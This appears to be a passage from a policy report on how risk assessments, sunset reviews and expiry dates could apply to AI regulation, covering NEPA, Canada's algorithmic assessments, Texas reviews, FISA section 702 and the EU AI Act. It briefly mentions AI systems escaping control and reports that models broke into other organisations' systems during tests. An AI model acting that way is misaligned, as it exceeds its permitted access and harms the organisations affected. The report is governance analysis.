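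The justices still expected the procedure to affect decisions. Most of the danger to the deer came from houses and shops that private owners would build near the resort, and the county regulated that development. The impact statement gave the county notice of the problem and time to change its zoning.

The ruling on worst cases matters more for long-range risk. The Council once required agencies to analyse the worst case when they lacked essential information, but in 1986 it replaced that rule with a duty to summarise the credible scientific evidence. The Supreme Court accepted the change, partly because the old rule could distort decisions by overemphasising "highly speculative harms". That concern is reasonable for a ski resort, but when the worst case is the main reason to study a hazard, as with a pandemic or an AI system that escapes control, the newer rule lets an agency concentrate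 on smaller, better-documented harms.

### Page limits, lost regulations and more deference

In 2023 Congress limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex proposals, excluding citations and appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish them. An agency can extend its deadline after consulting the applicant, and an applicant can ask a court to enforce a deadline the agency has missed. In July 2025 Congress added a fast track for sponsors who pay 125 per cent of the review's expected cost. They get a statement within a year of the notice that starts the review.

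The executive branch then withdrew the central regulations. President Carter had ordered the Council on Environmental Quality in 1977 to write rules binding every agency, and it issued them in 1978. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. The next month the Council issued an interim rule removing the regulations, effective in April, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final. An appeals court had already said in 2024 that the Council lacked the power to issue binding rules, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026).

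The Council received about 108,000 submissions on the withdrawal, of which some 90,000 were form letters and about 457 were unique comments. None changed its conclusion. Each agency's own procedures now govern its reviews, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Much of the detail had rested on a presidential order, so another president could remove it without asking Congress.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to interfere less with environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed railway of about 88 miles in north-eastern Utah, for which the federal rail regulator had produced a 3,600-page statement. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because it had not fully examined the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0, holding that the regulator did not have to consider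 projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Three of the eight agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning.

Courts must now give agencies "substantial deference" on what an environmental impact statement covers and how much detail it contains. A judge need not cancel a project's approval while the agency fixes a flawed statement, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out. The law review essay *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* treats the Supreme Court's ruling as part of the Court's wider retreat from environmental protection.

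The early results favour agencies. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, counts 31 appeals decided that year on NEPA grounds, of which agencies won 22 outright. Agencies won 92 per cent of the appeals decided after *Seven County*, which implies that they won a little under 60 per cent of those decided earlier in the year. The numbers are small and the cases differed, but a change of that size is consistent with judges following the instruction.

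### How long, how often in court, how accurate

State highway departments drafted 423 environmental impact statements in the summer of 1971, and most were shorter than 15 pages. From 2013 to 2018, final statements averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447, and their appendices averaged another 1,042, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Report on Length of Environmental Impact Statements* (2020). Regulations had recommended a 150-page limit for decades, but only 7 per cent of these statements met it. Now that the limit is law, agencies may move material into the appendices.

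The Council also measured how long 1,903 statements took. The median fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, when 41 per cent finished within two years. Agencies had begun many of the 2024 statements before the new deadline existed, so the deadline cannot explain most of the improvement. Faster reviews may also attract more lawsuits. R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies with short review times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face lawsuits as others. This is only a correlation, and logging on public land would probably attract lawsuits however long the reviews took.

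Estimates of how often reviews end in court differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things. One often-quoted figure is 0.22 per cent of all NEPA reviews. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* objects that this total includes huge numbers of routine exclusions, such as those for hiring and picnics. Bennon and Wilson looked only at large transport and energy projects that had completed full statements, and found that 28 per cent of the 355 faced lawsuits before construction. The rate was 50 per cent for pipelines and nearly two-thirds for solar farms. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, which uses a different sample, puts the rate at nearly a third for solar and half for wind. Both solar figures are far above the rate for ordinary reviews, but they do not give a firm estimate of the risk to a typical solar project.

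Agencies usually win lawsuits brought under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, and agencies prevailed in about 80 per cent of them. The law blog Legal Planet criticised the study for leaving out cases that ended in the lower courts. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, included those courts and put the median project's time in legal proceedings at one year and seven months. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) called the new work better but still significantly flawed, though neither side disputes that most challengers lose.

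Few researchers have checked whether the forecasts in environmental impact statements came true. In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher compared 239 forecasts from 29 statements with what happened after the projects went ahead. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were accurate without qualification. Many were too vague to be proved wrong, such as a prediction that an effect would be "minor" with no number attached. A 1991 audit of Australian assessments by the ecologist Ralf Buckley covered only testable numerical predictions and found them 44 per cent accurate on average. The US National Environmental Policy Act does not generally require agencies to check their forecasts afterward, so most never learn which of their methods work.

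It is harder to measure whether assessments change projects. In the Netherlands, Ernst ten Heuvelhof and Chris Nauta (1997) asked people involved in 100 assessed projects and found some influence in 79 per cent of them, though participants may overrate their own work. John Ruple and Mark Capone (2016) instead compared what companies proposed with what agencies approved in environmental impact statements for oil and gas projects in the western United States, and found that the approved versions did less environmental damage. Other laws that protect species and clean air probably account for some of the difference, and a company that expects to bargain may ask for more than it needs. Still, comparing the first proposal with the final approval is a good test, and few other kinds of risk analysis leave a record that allows it.

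### Applicants who write, opponents who sue

The 2023 amendments require agencies to let a project's sponsor prepare the statement under the agency's supervision. In practice the sponsor would pay a consulting firm to do it, according to Legal Planet's *NEPA and the Debt Deal* (2023). The agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for it. House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2023) objected that private applicants answer to shareholders, not the public.

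The objection is right about incentives. A consultant who wants another contract has a reason to call an effect minor, and an official with a two-year deadline and a 150-page limit has little time to redo the modelling. Consultants hired by applicants had already drafted many statements before 2023, so Congress mostly extended an existing practice. No study described here compares applicants' forecasts with agencies' own, which would show whether applicants are more optimistic. Any bias matters more after *Seven County*, because a judge who defers to the agency will in effect defer to whatever the agency accepted from the applicant.

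Developers make the opposite complaint, that opponents with private motives use the process to delay projects. The Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* describes Cape Wind, an offshore wind farm proposed near Massachusetts. Its permit took eight years, during which Senator Ted Kennedy, whose family home overlooked the site, called for more environmental review. Wealthy owners of beachfront property then backed 32 lawsuits against it. The developer won 31 of them, but the delay kept the wind farm from being built.

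This fits the definition of capture as well as a biased consultant does, since people used an environmental law to protect their view from a source of clean power. But most lawsuits aren't necessarily like this, and agencies still lose some cases because they overlooked something important. In early 2025, for example, an appeals court ruled against the Department of Transportation for failing to take a hard look at how a rule on liquefied natural gas would affect public safety. A shorter deadline for filing suit and faster hearings would reduce the value of delay without protecting bad statements, whereas deference to agencies protects both good and bad ones.

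### Canada scores its algorithms

Canada's government applies a much lighter version of the method to its own software. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of public administration, put the Directive on Automated Decision-Making into effect in 2019. The directive requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before they use a system that makes or helps make administrative decisions.

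The assessment is an online questionnaire. Recent versions have 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The risk questions cover, for example, how long the effects of a decision last, whether they are reversible, whether the people affected are vulnerable, and whether the algorithm is too complex to explain. Each answer carries points, and the tool converts the total into a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for mitigation, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The result determines the impact level and the duties that follow.

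| Level | Score | Outside review | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert source | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert source | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two expert sources | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

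The immigration department published an assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications from overseas by complexity, using rules drawn partly from past decisions. The department began testing the system in 2018 on applications from China and India, and later extended it to other countries. The system can mark a routine applicant as eligible, after which an officer checks for problems such as a criminal record and makes the final decision. It cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

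The questionnaire put the system at level II. The department therefore needed at least one outside review, a plain-language notice telling applicants about the automation, and a way of explaining refusals. The directive allowed a level II system to refuse applicants without human involvement, so on this point the department's design was stricter than the directive required.

The visa system also shows how a score can miss unequal treatment. It refuses nobody, but applicants it does not classify as routine wait for an officer's full review, while the others move quickly. If past decisions favoured some nationalities, the new rules may repeat the pattern by giving those applicants faster processing and less scrutiny. The questions about data and bias are meant to catch this, but the department answers them itself.

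The discount for mitigation gives departments a reason to rate their own safeguards generously. A system with a raw score of 54 per cent would be at level III, but enough points for mitigation lower the score to about 46 per cent, which is level II, where a human decision is no longer required. Rewarding good safeguards is sensible, but this discount can remove one of the most important ones in exchange for promises of others.

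Few departments seem to have completed an assessment. By 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, had identified 303 automated tools in Canada's public sector, nearly all of them federal, while the government's public list contained only 18 assessments. Many of the tools needed no assessment, because they make no decisions about individuals and so fall outside the directive. But each department decides whether its own tools are covered. The immigration department did no assessment for Chinook, software that officers use to process visa applications in bulk, because it said the software neither makes nor recommends decisions. Applicants' lawyers argued that Chinook should have been assessed because it changes what officers see and how fast they work.

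The Treasury Board reviews the directive regularly and has tightened it. Since 2023 the directive has required departments to publish at least a summary of the outside review, and it has covered internal uses such as hiring. It is still an instruction from ministers to officials. No independent body checks the answers, and an applicant cannot sue simply because a score was too low.

### The American versions for algorithms

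The White House budget office told US agencies in April 2025 to assess what it calls high-impact AI. Its memo, M-25-21, covers systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. For each system, the agency must document its purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk. Agencies must also test the systems before use, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems.

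That last condition is stronger than anything in NEPA, which never forbids a harmful project. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and the memo does not require agencies to publish the assessments. Outsiders can learn from the agency's yearly inventory that a system exists, and from published summaries that some requirements have been waived, but they cannot comment on an unpublished assessment the way Washington State's game department commented on the deer. The memo is also easy to replace, just as it replaced a Biden administration memo that was barely a year old.

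Colorado tried to put a similar duty on private companies. Its 2024 AI Act would have required businesses that use AI in important decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care to assess the risk of discrimination every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The attorney general could have demanded to see the assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it, and technology companies lobbied against it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the duty took effect, legislators replaced the act with a narrower one that dropped the impact assessments. The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and a chance for human review.

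Like Medicare's payment board, the measure ended before it had produced any results for its supporters to defend. Small businesses reasonably complained that they would have had to assess products whose inner workings only the supplier knew.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does.

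This kind of self-exemption weakens all types of assessment. New Zealand's government, for example, exempted its own cut to the long-term briefings from impact analysis. Under NEPA, outsiders can at least challenge an exclusion in court, though they are less likely to succeed since the *Seven County* decision.

### One project or a whole technology

An environmental statement works best on a proposal with a fixed place, purpose and set of alternatives. A general-purpose AI model has none of these. The same model may draft letters in one office and rank benefit claims in another, and its developer may change it every few weeks. The Canadian questionnaire and the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment therefore assess each use separately. This suits harms that arise from a particular use, such as a wrongly refused visa, but a department assessing its own use has no reason to examine whether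 the model could help someone attack a power grid.

Under NEPA, an agency may write a "programmatic" document on a whole policy or group of related actions, then rely on it for five years in shorter reviews of each project, unless substantial new circumstances arise. Similarly, a government testing body could assess an AI model's general abilities and dangers once, and each department that wanted to use the model would add a short assessment of its intended use. Five years would be far too long for AI, so departments should stop relying on the general assessment as soon as a new version is released or a new ability is discovered.

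Splitting assessment between a testing body and the departments can leave safeguards unexamined. In *Robertson*, the Forest Service postponed the details of how it would protect the deer to a later stage, and the Supreme Court accepted that. A testing body could likewise leave safeguards to the departments, while each department assumed the testing body had dealt with them. A law would have to say which of the two must examine each danger, and forbid use of the algorithm until both had finished.

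Cumulative risk is harder to assess. Suppose 40 agencies each buy a system from the same supplier, and each correctly finds that a failure would cause moderate harm. None of their assessments would cover the danger that one faulty update could stop all 40 systems on the same day, which a Finnish expert had described to the Committee for the Future. The Council's old regulations dealt with a similar problem by requiring agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other projects. Those regulations are no longer in force, and *Seven County* lets an agency leave out projects that are separate in time or place. An AI version would need someone to combine the assessments. The budget office already collects the agencies' inventories, so it could count how many critical services depend on each supplier and set a limit.

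Environmental scientists who knew their rivers and species still made vague predictions, and only some of the precise ones came true. Forecasts about AI deserve similar caution, since developers often discover what a model can do after releasing it. An assessment of AI should therefore contain predictions that someone can check, such as the number of serious errors expected in the first 10,000 decisions, and a date for checking them. A result much worse than predicted could automatically suspend the approval. Careless predictions would then have consequences for the agency, unlike the forecasts Culhane studied.

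NEPA itself cannot require such an assessment for the most capable models, because a company needs no federal permission to train one. A permit for its data centre would lead to a study of water and power. Congress would first have to create a federal decision that triggers an assessment, for example by requiring approval before a model is released or before the government buys it. It would also have to choose between the Council's two rules on uncertainty. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, the older rule, which made agencies analyse the worst case when they lacked essential information, looks like the better starting point. Agencies would object, as they did before 1986, that it encourages speculation unsupported by evidence. Requiring them to publish the chain of events behind each worst case would at least let outside experts identify implausible steps.

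## Sunset reviews and expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a legislature revisit a past decision by ending a law, programme or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Texas gives most of its state agencies such a date, and a permanent staff reviews each agency before the date arrives. The US Congress more often puts an expiry date on a single legal power, such as a surveillance authority. Both arrangements put pressure on lawmakers to vote, but only the Texas one guarantees them an analysis beforehand.

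### How Texas reviews its agencies

The Texas Legislature adopted its system in 1977. A commission of 12 runs it. The lieutenant governor appoints five senators and a member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and another member of the public. An agency that survives a review typically gets another 12 years. The commission has 134 bodies on its schedule up to 2037, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). A review works like this:

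1. The agency publishes an evaluation of itself, including problems it sees in its own work.
2. The commission's staff investigates. Anyone can talk to the staff in confidence at this stage, including people whom the agency regulates.
3. The staff publishes a report with recommendations, and the agency replies.
4. The commission holds a public hearing, then votes at a second meeting on what to recommend.
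5. The Legislature considers a bill that continues the agency and usually changes how it works. If no bill passes, the agency closes, with up to a year to wind up its business.

The staff must first ask whether Texas still needs the agency. Under the statutory criteria, they must also assess whether the agency's legally required reports are useful and how it oversees its own use of AI. River authorities and constitutionally created agencies go through the review without the threat of closure.

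The review of the Texas Lottery Commission shows the process from start to finish. The agency evaluated itself in 2023, and the staff report came out on 2 May 2024, according to the Texas Lottery Commission. The report found the agency "unwilling or unable to fully embrace some of its regulatory responsibilities", in the words of the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The sunset commission settled its recommendations by September and sent them to the Legislature in February 2025. Lawmakers introduced two bills to continue the agency but passed neither.

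By then some legislators wanted to end the lottery over allegations of wrongdoing. In 2023, for example, one group had bought nearly every possible combination of numbers and won a $95 million jackpot. A last attempt to abolish the lottery failed, according to The Texas Tribune's *Legislature clears the way for Texas Lottery to continue* (2025). Instead, the Legislature passed a late bill that moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, and the old commission closed on 1 September 2025. The bill adopted many of the review's recommendations and gave the lottery its own end date, 1 September 2029, with a narrower review before then. The staff's analysis had been public for about a year when legislators voted, so those who were angry about the jackpot already had a list of detailed reforms.

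### Do the reviews close agencies and save money?

The commission reports 603 reviews since 1977. They led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes and to merge or transfer 54 others, so about one review in six ended a body in its existing form. The Legislature has passed 80 per cent of the commission's statutory recommendations since 2001. The commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it.

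The savings deserve some scepticism. According to an older question-and-answer sheet by the Sunset Advisory Commission, the estimates come from fiscal notes, the official cost forecasts attached to bills, so they record what analysts expected a change to save. In 2025 one forecast, for placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes sooner, came to more than $147 million over five years, which exceeded the whole round's net total of $135 million. Even if every forecast came true, forty years of savings would be less than half of one per cent of a single two-year Texas budget, which now exceeds $300 billion. The reviews are still cheap, as the commission's own ratio implies that it has cost about $1.6 million a year.

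Other states had less success. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and by the early 1980s 36 states had one. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, found in 1982 that states had closed roughly one in five of the agencies they reviewed. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. Reviews took up a great deal of legislators' time, and the agencies that closed were mostly minor. Texas kept its system partly because it had hired permanent staff for the work. Without such staff, a part-time legislature would have to depend on the agency under review and its lobbyists for information.

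People also use bills that must pass to pursue unrelated goals. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that special interests had used sunset bills to enlarge the government, and proposed removing the threat of agency closure. Nobody had questioned the need for the state medical board, but in 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a routine bill extending it and four other agencies to force a special session on a measure restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The Legislature extended the agencies that summer and dropped the bathroom measure.

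### Section 702 and its many deadlines

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net. They also pick up messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. Congress has set an expiry date each time it has granted or renewed the power.

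| Congress acted | New expiry date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | 31 December 2012 | Original law |
| December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | The date only |
| January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | Rules on searches, and a court order before the FBI read some results in criminal cases |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | The date only, in the annual defence act |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Tighter approval of FBI searches, but more companies covered |
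| Mid-April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | The date only |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | The date only |

Congress has usually changed section 702 when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). This supports the main argument for expiry dates, which is that they make supporters of a power bargain with its critics. The 2024 law required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most FBI searches for Americans' data, and the deputy director to approve searches about politicians and journalists. The FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had begun tightening its rules before Congress acted, so the law does not account for the whole drop, although the approaching deadline probably influenced the FBI too.

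Enacting a rule did not ensure that the FBI followed it. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center and a long-standing critic of the programme, testified that the bureau never complied with the 2018 requirement in the six years it was in force. Deadlines also strengthen the agencies' bargaining position. The 2024 law extended section 702, with some exceptions, to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, and added international drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may collect intelligence. An amendment requiring a warrant for most searches failed in the House that year on a 212–212 tie.

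### The 2026 lapse

In April 2026 the House rejected a five-year renewal of the surveillance power and an 18-month one. Congress then extended the power for ten days. At the end of the month the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026), but the two chambers could not agree on reforms and extended the power for only six more weeks.

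By June the argument was no longer only about surveillance. President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting head of the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte was due to take over. Trump tied the extension to election legislation, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). On 11 June the House voted down another short extension, and section 702 expired the next day.

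The agencies kept collecting after the lapse because a special court approves the programme's procedures for a year at a time, and the law lets each approval run its full term even if section 702 expires. The court had given its latest approval on 17 March 2026, about a month before the April deadline, so collection can continue until March 2027. In 2024, too, news outlets reported a new one-year approval two weeks before the expiry date. The government could therefore secure up to a year of further collection just before each deadline. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers seemed in no hurry to act. Congress had no comparable extension when it faced the deadline set by Social Security's reserves in 1983, and it acted in time.

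Before the lapse, the Brennan Center pointed out that collection would continue, and urged members of Congress not to let fear push them into renewing the power without a warrant rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, preferred a lapse to a renewal without one. The intelligence agencies and the Republican leadership wanted an extension, and the government said that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily briefing relied on section 702. When a power ends, the work may also continue under another legal authority. Two Republican committee chairs asked the administration in June to draft an executive order to replace section 702 if necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Surveillance under such an order could escape the court review and reporting that Congress required under section 702.

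Supporters hope to revive section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) suggested that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. But the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees are among those pressing for an early renewal, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include section 702 in the bill. An expiry date can force Congress to deal with a subject, but party leaders still choose when to vote and what to attach.

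### Evidence that came late or from a weakened reviewer

Congress had little independent evidence for its 2026 votes. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal body that can see classified material, had previously uncovered violations under section 702. In January 2025 Trump fired its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican appointee and no quorum, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The board's staff still issued a report shortly before the April 2026 deadline. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed it as the work of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns. The firings fit this report's definition of capture better than most events described so far, because the president removed the reviewers the other party had recommended and the remaining board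 then backed his position. The remaining member may have reached that view honestly, but there was no other member to dissent.

Legislators also lacked the court's assessment. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, agreed to the six-week extension after intelligence committee leaders asked for the secret court's March opinion to be published within 15 days. It had not been published by 22 June, ten days after the power expired, or by early December. Members with security clearance could learn more than the public, but voters could not judge how their representatives had used the information.

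### A useful law that lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits when they shared technical details of cyberattacks with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Industry groups and members of both parties wanted to renew it. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee in charge, opposed renewing it without limits on how the government's cyber agency dealt with online speech. The House put a short extension into a spending bill, but the Senate did not pass the bill, and the law lapsed the same night the government shut down.

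Congress restored the law six weeks later, in the bill that ended the shutdown, but only until 30 January 2026. In June 2026, the House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) still listed the law's reauthorisation among dozens of unrelated measures. Good measurements of how much sharing stopped during the lapse are hard to find. The main lesson is that the choice of expiry date matters. This law expired on the last day of the government's financial year, so its renewal depended on a spending fight that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

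An AI reporting system may need similar legal protection. A company that expects the protection to lapse may stop sharing details of a dangerous failure just when other developers need them.

### Do expiry dates invite lobbying?

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the best-known academic case for expiry dates. An expiry date means that a law's supporters must assemble a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents having to assemble one to repeal it. Opponents may agree more easily to a temporary law, and legislators can use what they learn in its first few years to decide whether to renew it. Gersen thought temporary laws especially useful for newly recognised risks, when legislators know little and may overreact. They can also help Congress against the president, who can veto the repeal of a permanent power but cannot renew an expired one alone.

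Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argued in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary laws make planning harder, help legislators hide long-term costs, and give interest groups a new reason to lobby at each renewal. Kysar had earlier made this argument about tax breaks. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group that wants companies to pay more tax, counted more than 1,300 lobbyists who reported working between 2011 and 2013 on packages of expiring tax breaks.

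Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) estimated that 93 companies gained about $220 for every dollar they had spent lobbying for a one-off 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad. Their estimate does not show that the break's short life caused the spending. The evidence on donations is more circumstantial. Edward McCaffery and Linda Cohen (2006) argued that Congress kept voting on the estate tax for years without settling its future because the open question brought in money from both sides.

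Permanent laws attract lobbyists too. Managers of private investment funds pay a lower tax rate on much of their income under a rule with no expiry date, and their industry has fought off attempts to end it since at least 2007. George Yin, another tax scholar, also disputed the claim about hidden costs. Official estimates usually count a law's cost over ten years, so they count a temporary tax break again at each renewal but never include the cost of a permanent one after the tenth year. An expiry date changes who has to lobby. Beneficiaries of a temporary tax break must keep asking for it, while companies restrained by a temporary regulation need only wait for it to expire.

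### Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

American legislators have put expiry dates on both restrictions on AI companies and exemptions for them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would make developers submit their most powerful models to a federal testing programme. The programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would gain most from a lapse, since they face fines of at least $1 million a day under the programme. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for a permanent framework within 360 days and update it at least yearly, which would give Congress evidence for the renewal decision. But the secretary would be reporting on whether to keep a programme they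 run.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. State regulators and AI safety campaigners would have had to wait for the ban to expire. Senators considered cutting the period to five years, then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced that September, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in all. Companies would have to reapply to keep them.

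Utah has already renewed an AI law. Its 2024 act, which set up a state AI office and made some businesses tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI, was due to expire on 1 May 2025. The legislature moved the date to 1 July 2027 and, in a separate bill, narrowed the disclosure duty. Businesses that dislike the duty may want the law to lapse in 2027, but the office can also grant companies temporary relief from state rules while they test products, which gives the same industry a reason to want the law renewed. Combining a restriction with something the restricted companies value is one way to avoid what happened to Medicare's payment board, whose opponents had nothing to lose from its repeal.

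Other proposals schedule reviews instead of an ending. The July 2026 text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors have since revised, required a Commerce Department official to review the rules for developers' safety plans at least once a year. Every two years the official would also review the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers, and publish the reasons for changing them or not. However, the official could only raise the thresholds. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, the official could find that the law had missed it but could not lower the threshold to cover it. Under California's SB 53, the state's technology department must advise the legislature every year from January 2027 on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The department can recommend broadening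 or narrowing them, but the legislature doesn't have to respond.

### Getting risk evidence in before the vote

A renewal of AI powers would need a reviewer who does not run the programme or depend on the companies it tests. The reviewer would need access to developers' private test results, and a budget and members that the president could not remove during the review. If enacted in early 2027, the Hawley–Blumenthal programme would expire in early 2034. The Texas lottery report came 16 months before the agency closed, and a similar margin would put the AI report in late 2032. Committees could hold hearings and developers could reply over the next few months, and the reviewer should then update the findings shortly before the vote.

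The report should answer questions that bear on the vote, such as which dangers the tests caught, which incidents they missed, and which existing powers would remain if the programme ended. It should also compare the programme's earlier forecasts with what happened. The public version should appear before the vote, and every member who will vote should have access to any classified part. If Congress had made publication of the court's opinion a condition for extending section 702, instead of settling for a request, the government would have had a reason to publish it quickly.

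Legislators must also decide what happens if the report is late. Letting the programme lapse would reward a developer that withheld evidence, while extending it indefinitely would reward an agency that delayed its own review. Allowing only a single six-month extension limits both incentives. The expiry date should fall well away from the end of the financial year and the last weeks of a Congress.

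The other option is to put the expiry date on a company's permission. When the European Union approves a drug early on incomplete evidence, the approval already lasts only one year, and the manufacturer must apply to renew it. A law could treat the most capable AI models the same way, with approvals that lapse unless the developer supplies new safety evidence. Developers would have to produce the analysis to stay in business, and delay would hurt them instead of the regulator. Kysar's warning still applies, since frequent renewals give companies frequent reasons to press for leniency. A scientific agency that publishes its reasons may resist that pressure better than a legislature, but it would need protection from dismissals like those that emptied the privacy board.

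## Expert alerts and scheduled reviews in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to review parts of the law on a schedule, but the law has no expiry date. It also gives a panel of independent scientists a formal way to warn the Commission about a dangerous model. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties start later. In the summer of 2026, two American companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the EU postponed many of its rules six days before they were due to apply.

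### From a warning to an order

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these duties.

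Article 90, as reproduced in *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on either of two grounds. It may suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The steps that follow combine choices and duties:

| Step | Who acts | May or must |
|---|---|---|
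| Issue an alert (Article 90) | A majority of the panel | May |
| Evaluate the alert and decide whether to act | AI Office | Must, within two weeks |
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Commission | May |
| Supply them | Developer | Must |
| Evaluate the model, if necessary with access to its source code (Article 92) | AI Office | May |
| Give access for the evaluation | Developer | Must |
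| Request safeguards, limits on sale, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Commission | May |
| Carry out the request | Developer | Must, or risk a fine |

The fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to impose it on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission may demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

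The developer has little choice once the Commission acts, but the Commission can stop at any point. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to. The Act's preamble suggests something firmer, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (European Commission, *Recital 163*), but preambles to EU laws are not binding.

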